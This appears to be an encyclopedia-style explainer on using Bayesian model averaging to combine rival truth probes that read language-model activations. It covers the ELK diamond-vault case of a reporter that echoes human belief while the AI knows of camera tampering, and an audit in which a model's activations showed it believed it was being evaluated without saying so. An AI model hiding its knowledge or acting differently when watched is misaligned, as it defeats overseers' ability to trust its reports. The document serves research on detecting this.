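# Bayesian model averaging over candidate truth probes

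## What are candidate truth probes, and why do several survive?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To do this, it computes large arrays of numbers, which often carry information that doesn't appear in the text. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model treats a given statement as true. Several probes can fit all the evidence their developers have and still disagree about a new statement. Bayesian model averaging is a general statistical method for handling such disagreements. It keeps every candidate, weights each by the probability that it is the right one, and gives the weighted average of their answers. Statisticians usually apply it to rival models of the same quantity, but rival truth probes may be measuring different quantities, which causes most of the difficulty.

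### Activations and probes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists using the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bat", whose numbers may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the passage. The numbers that a model computes while processing a text are its activations. They are meaningless to a human reader on their own, which is why Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe them in words.

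A probe is a much simpler tool. Let x be the activation at one token in one layer, a list of d numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is the list of weights and p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Developers fit w and b to labeled examples. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie. Keller and Eisenmann point out that neuroscientists do much the same with brain scans. But each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas anyone who runs a language model can read each of its activations exactly.

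To build a truth probe, developers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and fit the probe's weights to those labels. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that Lennart Bürger and colleagues built for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. It read from layer 12 and correctly classified 94% of a test set of clear truths and lies. So when a model writes something false, the correct answer may still have been readable partway through its computation.

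This kind of accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Early truth probes failed on changes as simple as negating the statement, according to the short history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), and researchers have since suspected that such probes detect something that merely accompanies truth in their training data. Geometry gives some reason to expect this. An activation typically holds thousands of numbers. If there are fewer labelled statements than numbers in the activation, then, barring coincidences in the data, infinitely many directions separate the true statements from the false ones without error. The labels narrow the choice to a set of probes, and a preference built into the fitting procedure, such as one for small weights, picks one of them. A candidate truth probe is any probe that fits the available evidence about truth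 well enough to be a serious contender.

### Knowledge that the model has and its users lack

Asking a model directly is not always enough, because its answers may not reflect its internal state. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which its activations indicated that it believed it was being evaluated, but its text never mentioned this. The gap may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues for inspecting activations directly, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

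Researchers mostly use working definitions of what a model "believes". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer that its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines belief more abstractly, as the value that the model's representation of the world makes most probable. It calls an answer honest if it reports that value and truthful if it reports the real one, so a model with a mistaken belief can give an honest answer that is false.

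Friedl and colleagues also distinguish what a person can observe from what is latent, or hidden, for that person. Suppose a drone streams its laser-ranging data to its operator. The drone's software can infer the size and distance of the objects ahead from this data, but the operator cannot interpret the cloud of points, so those sizes and distances are latent for the operator. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report its best estimate of such things, even when nobody can check the report.

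The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system runs a vault full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast footage looks best to human evaluators, who rely on the footage because most of the sequences are too complicated for them to follow. Suppose that under one of these sequences a thief removes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on the pedestal. The predictor forecasts this footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could not predict the result of such a complicated chain of events unless its computation took the tampering into account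 somewhere.

That inference is persuasive if the predictor correctly predicts complex and unusual footage, but much less so if it has only learned that vault cameras nearly always show diamonds.

### The belief probe and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a second component, called a reporter, to get at the predictor's information. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. A truth probe is a very small reporter. Developers would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is crude enough for a human to notice, and hope it still answers correctly in hard ones.

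Two quite different reporters pass this training. The first is the direct translator, called the belief probe here, which converts the predictor's representation of the situation into an answer. If the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the belief probe finds the position that holds the diamond and converts it into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The second is the human simulator, which uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a human who saw them would conclude, right or wrong.

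A separating question is one on which two candidate probes give different answers. "Is the diamond still there?", asked after the tampering, separates the belief probe from the human simulator because the model represents the theft and the human is unaware of it. In the training cases, the two probes give the same answer to this question because the model's representation of the diamond's location and a well-informed human's judgment of it both match the real location. A training loss depends only on how a probe's answers compare with the labels, so probes with the same answers have the same loss, for any loss function and any number of labels. Only labels from cases where the human evaluator is mistaken could distinguish the two probes, and the evaluator cannot supply those.

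Friedl and colleagues give a less exotic example, in which a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model may have learned to predict correctness or to predict the engineer's verdict. Both policies fit the labels, but they differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call the second policy an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person, and prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can rule it out with certainty.

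Errors in the labels put the belief probe at a further disadvantage. If the training set includes a convincing fake and the evaluator marks the diamond as present, the human simulator matches the wrong label, and the belief probe's correct answer is scored as an error. The belief probe also loses points wherever the human is right and the model is wrong. Trusted labels, which are true/false labels that the developers have good reason to think correct, prevent only the first kind of loss.

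Labels from better-informed humans can rule out some wrong reporters, but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, who would miss the operator's trick. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a human could devise, fits all the new labels and still fails when a theft depends on physics that no human understands.

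The human simulator in the vault story carries out a long chain of inference, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum of activations. A linear probe can therefore be a human simulator only if the model has already computed what a human would believe and the result is in activations the probe can read. Models do compute what characters in a story believe. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two models of about seven billion parameters in which linear probes could separately decode what a character believed and what was true. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the models' answers to questions about beliefs.

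Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where models separate belief from reality. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue" and the information that it is really red, a capable model answers blue about Anna and red about the world. They found that the part of the activations that stores a colour doesn't record whether it is Anna's belief or the real colour, since altering that part shifted answers about reality about as strongly as answers about Anna. A different part, active where the question appears in the text, selects which colour the model reports. A probe that reads the stored value might therefore pick up a belief or a fact, depending on which one the surrounding text calls for. These findings don't involve an evaluator whom the text never mentions, so they make a linear human simulator plausible without showing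 that one exists in any given model.

### Probes that track something else

Candidates can also fit the labels for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues ran versions of eight published truth, lie and deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using test sets in which truth is negatively correlated with a feature that normally accompanies it. In one set, the model receives a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and anything lower means the ranking is reversed. A probe trained on simple factual statements reached 0.899 at distinguishing the assistant's true answers from the false answers of role-played flat-earthers and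 medieval physicians. On the bracket test its AUROC fell to 0.105, meaning that it scored the false answer higher in about nine pairs out of ten. Every other published probe also scored below 0.5 on that test, except one that reversed the ranking on other tests.

The same researchers repaired this fault by adding training questions on which the model is told to give the wrong answer. The resulting probe scored a perfect 1.000 on the bracket test and on two others, one for how likely an answer is and one for what a persona privately believes. The repair worked because people know what 7 + 6 is and can label as many questions like it as they want. It probably did not remove every fault of this kind. On another model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same persona's instructions, so it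 must have been following a feature that nobody has yet named.

### Three probes and one number

Three probes, applied to the question "Is the diamond still there?", are enough to show the problem. B is the belief probe, H is the human simulator, and S is a surface-feature probe, which tracks how expected an answer is given the text before it. Each probe outputs a probability of either 0.9, meaning "very probably still there", or 0.1, meaning "very probably gone".

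| Situation | B | H | S | Trusted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera works and the diamond is on its pedestal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | true |
| The camera works and shows a robber leaving with the diamond | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | false |
| The thief has tampered with the camera, which shows a diamond | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | none |

After a hundred labels of the first two kinds, the three probes have identical records. Developers can still easily separate H from S by showing the robbery in plain view after a run of wrong answers that makes "yes" the expected reply. H then gives 0.1, S gives 0.9, and any observer can supply the label. H and B are harder to separate because they differ only where observers fail. Similar ties also occur outside thought experiments. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, obtained two probes that both passed validation perfectly but ranked the decisive cases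 in nearly opposite order.

Trusted labels are scarce where the answer matters most. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) represent this situation as an easy set of questions with labels and a hard set without any. They warn that in the hard set, other features, such as human beliefs, may stand out more in the model than truth does. One of their two hopes is that at least one of several predictors will be right. But the vault's guards need a single number to decide whether to raise the alarm, so someone has to combine 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 into one.

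That person could report only the probe that seems most trustworthy, which here gives 0.1 or 0.9. They could abstain whenever the candidates disagree and send someone to look inside the vault. They could report the worst case, 0.1, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed theft. Or they could average the probes, which with equal weights gives about 0.63. This average is above one half, on the side of no theft, only because the same footage made two of the three probes wrong.

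## How does Bayesian model averaging turn several probes into one answer?

Bayesian model averaging starts by giving each candidate probe a prior weight, then uses the labels to raise or lower that weight according to how well the probe predicts them. An equal-weight average gives every probe the same weight, however well it predicts the labels.

Statisticians developed the method because analysts often try several models, choose one, and carry on as if it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, argued that this makes conclusions overconfident because it ignores doubt about the choice of model. A developer who keeps only the probe with the best validation score makes the same mistake. In the paper's examples, averaging improved predictions on new data, though sometimes not by much. One example sorted patients with a liver disease into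 risk groups. Of the patients whom averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% for a standard way of selecting a single model. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician David Draper called this result "hardly a rousing victory" and calculated standard errors of five and six percentage points for the two figures.

### The two formulas

Let M₁ to M_K be the candidate probes and D the labels. The posterior weight of candidate k is

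P(M_k | D) = P(M_k) × P(D | M_k) / Σ_j P(M_j) × P(D | M_j)

Here P(M_k) is the prior weight, and P(D | M_k) is the probability that the candidate gave to the labels that actually turned up. The denominator only makes the weights add up to 1. For a new question x, the weighted average is

P(true | x, D) = Σ_k P(M_k | D) × p_k(x)

where p_k(x) is the probability that candidate k outputs for that question. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the general versions of both formulas.

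For a finished probe, P(D | M_k) is a product with one factor per label. A probe that outputs 0.9 for a statement contributes a factor of 0.9 if the label is "true" and 0.1 if it is "false". If a probe outputs only 0.9 or 0.1 and its answers match r of n labels, the product is 0.9^r × 0.1^(n−r). Monteith, Carroll and colleagues describe the general form of this rule in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, with an error rate ε in place of 0.1. The rule treats each label as the probe's answer, flipped at random with probability ε.

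### The vault question with twenty labels

Suppose the developers hold back 20 labelled questions about the vault. In a few of them, a robbery is plainly visible after a run of wrong answers, and the surface-feature probe S fails on these. The belief probe B and the human simulator H agree on all 20 questions. They get 19 right and miss one because both misread a blurred frame. S gets 16 right.

B and H each gave the labels a probability of 0.9^19 × 0.1, or about 0.0135. S gave them 0.9^16 × 0.1^4, or about 0.0000185. Each extra error replaces a factor of 0.9 with a factor of 0.1, so with three extra errors, S gave the labels a probability 9³ = 729 times lower than B or H did. On the question about the tampered camera, B outputs 0.1, while H and S output 0.9.

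| | Weight of B | Weight of H | Weight of S | Average on the vault question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors, no labels | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.63 |
| Equal priors, 20 labels | 0.4997 | 0.4997 | 0.0007 | 0.50 |
| H simpler by 10 bits, 20 labels | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.90 |

The labels all but eliminate S. They don't change the odds between B and H, whose products are equal, so the even split in the second row comes from the prior. The third row uses a simplicity prior, which halves a candidate's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If H takes 10 bits fewer than B and S, its prior weight is 2^10, or 1,024, times that of either. The average then rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and the guards hear that the diamond is very probably safe, although the labels favour neither B nor H. Four trusted labels from tampered footage, each favouring B by 9 to 1, would outweigh H's 10-bit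 advantage, but the developers have no such labels.

The product also relies on each label being a separate piece of evidence. If S made its three extra errors on three frames of the same robbery, it would be fairer to count them as one error, and the odds against S would be 9 to 1 instead of 729 to 1.

### Raw scores and calibrated probabilities

The calculation used each 0.9 as a probability, which is valid only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements it scores at 0.9 are true. A probe can rank statements well and still be poorly calibrated. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes on four models of two to eight billion parameters to predict whether answers to medical exam questions were correct. On questions phrased as in a textbook, the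 mean AUROC was 0.775, well above guessing. But across 16 combinations of model and writing style, the probes' probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.341 on average.

The usual repair is Platt scaling, which converts a raw score s into 1 / (1 + e^(As + B)), where the constants A and B are fitted to held-out labels (this B is a number, not the belief probe). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a refinement that helps when labels are few. With N true examples, the target for each is (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1. Ten true examples give a target of 11/12, which keeps the fitted probabilities from approaching certainty just because the probe separated a small sample perfectly. In the medical experiment, Platt scaling reduced the average error to 0.135, a large improvement, but 15 of the 16 combinations still exceeded 0.05, the conventional limit for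 good calibration.

Poor calibration distorts the weights as well as the average. Suppose two probes give the same verdict on every question, but one outputs 0.99 or 0.01 and the other 0.9 or 0.1. If both are right on all 20 labels, the bolder probe's weight grows by a factor of 1.1^20, or about 6.7, relative to the other's. If both miss one, the more cautious probe leads by about 1.6 to 1. Both shifts come entirely from the difference in confidence. In the vault example, S outputs 0.9 but is right only 80% of the time. If a separate set of labels had led the developers to lower its confidence to 0.8 and raise that of B and H to 0.95, the odds against S would have been about 419 to 1. S loses either way, but such a change could decide the result when the probes' weights are closer.

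Calibration on easy questions also doesn't guarantee calibration on hard ones. H could be perfectly calibrated on every case that people can label and still output 0.9 for tampered footage, where the diamond is always gone. Even writing style can matter a great deal. For one model that Mishra and colleagues examined, the best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on how the question was phrased.

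### Candidates whose weights are not yet fixed

Developers may also want to compare kinds of probe before fitting them, for example a linear probe on layer 12 against a small neural network on the same layer. Such a candidate covers many possible settings of the weights w, so P(D | M) has to average over all of them:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | w, M) × P(w | M) dw

This is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) define it in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* as the probability of generating the data with weights drawn at random from the prior P(w | M). Developers who fit probes with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, already use such a prior implicitly. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that the penalty corresponds to a bell curve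 centred on zero.

The integral penalizes flexibility even without a prior that favors simpler candidates. Suppose one candidate has a single fixed direction, which gives the 20 labels a probability of 0.0135. A second candidate can use any of 1,000 directions, with equal prior probability. One of them fits just as well as the fixed direction, and the other 999 do no better than coin flips, which give the labels a probability of 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The second candidate's marginal likelihood is the average over all 1,000, about 0.0000145. That is roughly 930 times lower than the first candidate's, a penalty of nearly 10 bits, even though the best directions fit equally well.

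Immer and colleagues used the marginal likelihood to choose probes for 28 language tasks. It always ranked the activations of a trained model above random numbers, whereas some earlier comparisons based on accuracy had ranked random numbers as high or higher.

However, Gelman (2011) points out in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* that the method can depend heavily on the width of the prior over the weights, even when that width makes no difference to the fitted model's predictions. In an example from Yao, widening the prior on an unknown mean tenfold divides the marginal likelihood by about ten. Linear truth probes partly avoid this problem. If some directions separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly, a very wide prior turns the probe into a yes/no rule, and the marginal likelihood levels off at the share of directions that get every label right. If no direction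 separates them, the marginal likelihood keeps shrinking as the prior widens, so the candidate's weight in the average depends on a prior width that the developers may have picked for convenience.

The marginal likelihood also answers a slightly different question from the one developers usually have. It equals a product in which the candidate predicts each label after training on the earlier ones:

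P(D | M) = P(D₁ | M) × P(D₂ | D₁, M) × P(D₃ | D₁, D₂, M) × …

The first few factors measure how well the candidate predicts with almost no training. Lotfi and colleagues show that a candidate can do badly on these and still predict best once trained. They also found that in some comparisons of neural networks, a higher marginal likelihood went with lower accuracy on new data. As a partial remedy, they drop the early factors. Held-out fit, as in the vault calculation, follows the same idea: the developers fit each probe on one set of labels, freeze it, and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the labels in another set. This penalizes a flexible probe only for the errors that its flexibility causes, so any further preference for simplicity has to come from the prior. Developers who combine the full marginal likelihood with a simplicity prior may penalize the same flexibility twice.

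### Unsure probes and conflicting probes

An average of 0.50 can mean that every probe outputs 0.5, or that one outputs 0.1 and another 0.9. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) describes both causes for sets of neural networks in general. If every probe outputs 0.5, the model may have no useful information about the diamond. But if B and H conflict, the model may well represent a theft that the footage hides, and the guards should check the vault.

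The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to report each candidate's output and weight next to the average. A single measure of spread can also do it. The entropy of a probability p, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measures uncertainty in bits: it is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard decomposition:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the candidates + disagreement

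The disagreement term is how much someone would learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which candidate is right. If all the probes output 0.5, the decomposition is 1.00 = 1.00 + 0 bits. In the vault example with equal priors, each probe has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the decomposition is 1.00 = 0.47 + 0.53 bits.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) calls this second part reducible because more data normally narrows the range of plausible candidates. In the vault, only labels on questions that separate the candidates would reduce it.

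The measure also uses the posterior weights, so a strong prior can hide the conflict. When H is 10 bits simpler, the disagreement falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.002, even though B still outputs 0.1. A report meant to warn of conflicts should also include the unweighted range of outputs, here 0.1 to 0.9, across all candidates that predict the labels well.

### Soft selection: Minka against Domingos

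Averaging several classifiers usually helps, but Bayesian averaging can perform poorly despite its theoretical backing. In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, Domingos (2000) used it to combine sets of rules and found consistently higher error rates than with two cruder techniques. One was bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and gives each one vote. Domingos blamed overfitting. As Monteith and colleagues summarize his argument, slight differences in error rate gave the most accurate classifier far more weight than the others.

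Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the method works as intended, but as "soft model selection" rather than combination. The formulas assume that exactly one candidate generated all the data, and the weights represent uncertainty about which one. As labels accumulate, that uncertainty shrinks and the average approaches the answer of a single candidate. In support, Minka cited Domingos's own earlier paper, *Why does bagging work?* (1997), which had asked whether bagging succeeds by approximating a Bayesian average. By Minka's account, that paper showed that combining classifiers works instead because a combination can express rules that no single member can.

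Minka illustrated this with three overlapping circles, each serving as a candidate classifier. A point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, so an equal vote of the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging wrongly assumes that one circle generated the labels. As the training set grows, it moves its weight onto the circle that fits slightly better than the others, and its accuracy falls.

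Domingos and Minka agree that nearly all the weight goes to the best-fitting candidate, but they disagree about whether that is a fault of the method or of how people use it. Monteith and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 data sets and again found Bayesian averaging less accurate than bagging, with a mean accuracy of 81.6% against 82.8%. Three of the data sets account for about 85% of that gap. On one of them, yeast, Bayesian averaging reached 31% and bagging 60%. On most of the other 47, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other.

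How strongly Minka's objection applies to truth probes depends on how the candidates are related. Probes that read the same belief from different layers, each with its own errors, resemble the circles, and methods that look for the best mixture, such as stacking or Bayesian model combination, suit them better. With B and H, however, nobody wants to know a fixed blend of the model's beliefs and a person's. Developers want to select one candidate, so a method that selects softly is at least designed to give the right kind of answer.

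### What the right candidate means when people supply the labels

The posterior weight of a probe is the probability that it generated the labels, given that one of the candidates did. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, call this a closed-world interpretation because it assumes that the list includes an adequate candidate. Developers instead want the probability that the probe measures what the model believes, which can be close to zero even when the posterior weight is close to one.

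Suppose a person watches the footage, forms a judgment and writes down "true" or "false". H describes that process almost exactly. By the formulas' standard, H is the right candidate, and B only happens to agree with it on the labelled questions. Each convincing fake that the person mislabels multiplies the odds in favour of H by 9. This update is correct, because the labels do come from the person's judgment.

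Now suppose someone opens the vault each time and records what is inside. Neither B nor H generated these labels, because the model is sometimes mistaken and so are people. All the candidates are then strictly false, a situation called misspecification, and it is no longer obvious what a weight of 0.5 is a probability of. Vassend's *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2022) calls this the interpretive problem and offers two solutions. A weight may express how strongly one believes that a candidate is the closest to the truth, or how strongly one would believe it on the false supposition that one of the candidates is true. *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), a reply, accepts both ideas in outline but corrects the technical details. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) treats the weights in its averaging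 method as degrees of trust in each model's predictive accuracy.

Each of these readings fits the arithmetic, but none of them refers to the model's beliefs. A probe can be the closest to the truth on ordinary footage, or the most reliable predictor of labels like those already collected, and still be a human simulator. A developer who thinks B is the belief probe needs some other reason, perhaps from studying how the model computes its answers. Since B and H give identical probabilities to every label, that reason can affect their relative weights only through the prior.

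## Why does the average usually collapse onto one probe?

For two candidate probes, the weighting rule fits on one line if the odds are measured in bits, meaning base-2 logarithms:

log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + Σ log₂(p₁ / p₂)

The sum runs over the labels, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two probes gave to each observed label. A total of ten bits in either direction means odds of 1,024 to 1, so the average is practically one probe's answer. The total can get that far from zero because the labels separate the candidates, or because the prior was already lopsided and the labels don't separate them. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024) note in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* that the weights collapse as data accumulate in all but a few special cases, and that a fresh sample can change which model gets the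 weight.

### Collapse from the labels

Suppose one probe reads layer 12 of a model and another reads layer 20. Both assign 90% confidence to every answer they give. On 100 held-out labels, the layer-12 probe gets 85 right and the layer-20 probe gets 80.

When both probes are right or both are wrong, p₁ equals p₂ and the label adds nothing to the sum. Each disagreement adds or subtracts log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits. The layer-12 probe is right on five more disagreements than the layer-20 probe, so it gains 15.8 bits, or odds of 9⁵ (59,049) to 1. With equal priors, the layer-20 probe gets a weight of about 0.00002, although it was right 80% of the time.

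More labels make the collapse more extreme. If the gap in accuracy stays at five percentage points, each label adds an average of 0.05 × 3.17, or about 0.16 bits, so the sum grows in proportion to the number of labels while the prior term stays fixed. After 1,000 labels the expected margin is 50 answers, and the odds are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. A smaller gap only delays the collapse. If two probes are half a percentage point apart, the odds reach 59,049 to 1 after about 1,000 labels.

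An ordinary significance test gives a much weaker verdict on the same 100 labels. Suppose the probes disagree on 15 of them, and the layer-12 probe is right on 10 and the layer-20 probe on 5. A sign test asks how often two equally good probes would split their disagreements at least this unevenly by luck. The answer is about 30% of the time. The same two scores are also compatible with fewer or more disagreements:

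| Disagreements | Layer 12 right | Layer 20 right | Posterior odds | Two-sided sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 59,049 to 1 | p = 0.06 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 59,049 to 1 | p = 0.30 |
| 35 | 20 | 15 | 59,049 to 1 | p = 0.50 |

The odds are the same in every row because they depend only on the margin. A p-value and posterior odds measure different things, so they needn't match. They differ here because the Bayesian formula assumes that one of the two probes produced the labels, apart from random errors in 10% of them. That probe should then match about 13 or 14 of the 15 disputed labels, but the layer-12 probe matches only 10 and the layer-20 probe only 5. This split has a probability of about 0.01 if the layer-12 probe is the source and 0.0000002 if the layer-20 probe is. If neither is the source and each disputed label is equally likely to match either probe, the probability is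 0.09. The odds of 59,049 to 1 therefore compare a poor explanation with a much worse one, and omit a third that makes the split nearly nine times as probable as the layer-12 explanation does.

Calibration doesn't remove the problem. If the developers lower the stated confidence of the two probes to 0.85 and 0.80, matching their actual scores, the odds are still about 2,400 to 1. Which probe wins can also depend on the sample of labels. If, in the long run, the layer-12 probe alone is right on 10% of questions and the layer-20 probe alone on 5%, the worse probe would still come out ahead in about 8% of samples of 100 labels, with odds of at least 9 to 1.

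### The candidate closest to the labels

If the right candidate is on the list and its predictions differ from the others', the developers want the average to collapse, because there is no reason to keep including probes that the labels have ruled out. Collapse becomes a problem under misspecification, when none of the candidates is exactly right.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior still ends up confined to a limited set of possibilities, but that this set may have more than one member and that the weights within it need not settle down. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, later proved a more general result about where the weight goes. It gathers near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the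 process that produced the data. For a probe, this divergence is the average log-probability per label that it loses compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the approximate rule:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × e^(−n(d − d*))

Here n is the number of labels, d is the candidate's divergence and d* is the smallest divergence on the list. The layer-20 probe loses 0.16 bits per label more than the layer-12 probe, and because the weights depend exponentially on n, the layer-12 probe has nearly all the weight within a hundred labels. The size of d* doesn't matter, so a list of terrible probes collapses as fast as a list of excellent ones if the gaps between their divergences are the same.

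As Gelman and Shalizi point out, the closest candidate can still be wrong about the quantity that matters. Suppose that one label in a hundred comes from a convincing fake that the human evaluator marked as real, and that the belief probe B and the human simulator H agree on everything else. H is closer to the labels, so the weight shifts to H. If each fake favours H by a factor of 9, the expected odds in favour of H after 1,000 labels are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, enough to overcome any prior advantage for B smaller than about 32 bits.

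### Equally wrong candidates

When two candidates are equally far from the truth, the sum of log ratios has no trend, and it seems natural to expect the weights to stay near one half. They don't. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, explain why with a coin. The coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% of the time and that it does so 80% of the time. Each head adds two bits in favour of 0.8, and each tail adds two bits in favour of 0.2, so the evidence is

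2 × (heads − tails) bits

If 55 of 100 coin flips are heads, the evidence favours a heads probability of 0.8 over one of 0.2 by 20 bits, or about a million to one. With 45 heads, it favours 0.2 by the same amount. A fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided more than a third of the time.

The evidence is a random walk that moves two bits up or down at every flip. After n flips it is typically about 2√n bits from zero, which is 20 bits after 100 flips and 200 bits after 10,000. It returns to zero roughly √n times in n flips, and the weights are briefly equal at each return. But these returns become rarer, and at a randomly chosen moment one hypothesis nearly always has almost all the weight.

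In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied how common this is. They were trying to explain a reporting habit in evolutionary biology. Researchers compare possible family trees of species by their posterior probabilities, and so many of these come out at 100% that it is common to report only the ones that don't. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 positions in the DNA. In simulations where three species split from each other at the same moment, so no pair is more closely related than any other, large data sets sometimes still strongly supported one of the three trees that pair two species together.

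Their simplest case is again a fair coin, this time with hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.6. They calculated how often the weight of one hypothesis would fall between 0.01 and 0.99, leaving some real doubt:

| Flips | Share of data sets that leave real doubt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

Neither hypothesis is better, so the flips contain no information for choosing between them. More data only make the arbitrary winner look more certain. *Bayesian model selection shows extremely polarized behavior when the models are wrong* (2018), a news report on the work, compares the method to a sage who, when asked whether a grey world is black or white, answers "black" one day and "white" the next with total confidence.

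Exact ties are unusual, so a variation on this example matters more in practice. If the hypotheses are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth and will eventually get nearly all the weight. But Yang and Zhu write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". After 1,000 flips, the worse hypothesis has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of this error stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611, and sets of trusted labels are often within that range.

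The problem arises only when the candidates err in opposite directions. If the hypotheses for a fair coin are 0.4 and 0.42, both are too low, and the better one dominates. Similarly, if the layer-20 probe makes all the mistakes of the layer-12 probe and a few more, every disagreement counts against it, as in the first row of the sign-test table. If the two probes make different mistakes, some disagreements favor one and some favor the other, so chance has much more influence on the result.

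Yang and Zhu distinguish this "ugly" behaviour, where the weights go to 0 or 1 at random, from two milder kinds. In the "bad" kind, the candidates become indistinguishable once they are fitted to enough data. The weights then vary between data sets and can land anywhere from 0 to 1, however much data there is. For example, suppose a balance is accurate, but one hypothesis is that it reads too low by some unknown amount and the other is that it reads too high. If the true measurement error is larger than in either hypothesis, extreme weights become common here too. In the "good" kind, the candidates are identical or overlap where they fit best, and the weights settle at a fixed value. This happens with B and H on labels where they always agree. The weights of two identical candidates settle at their priors, which are one half each in Yang and Zhu's examples because they used equal priors throughout.

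### Counting the labels for less

One response is to give the labels less influence. Grünwald and van Ommen discuss a tempered likelihood, in which an exponent η, the learning rate, weakens the evidence:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × P(labels | candidate)^η

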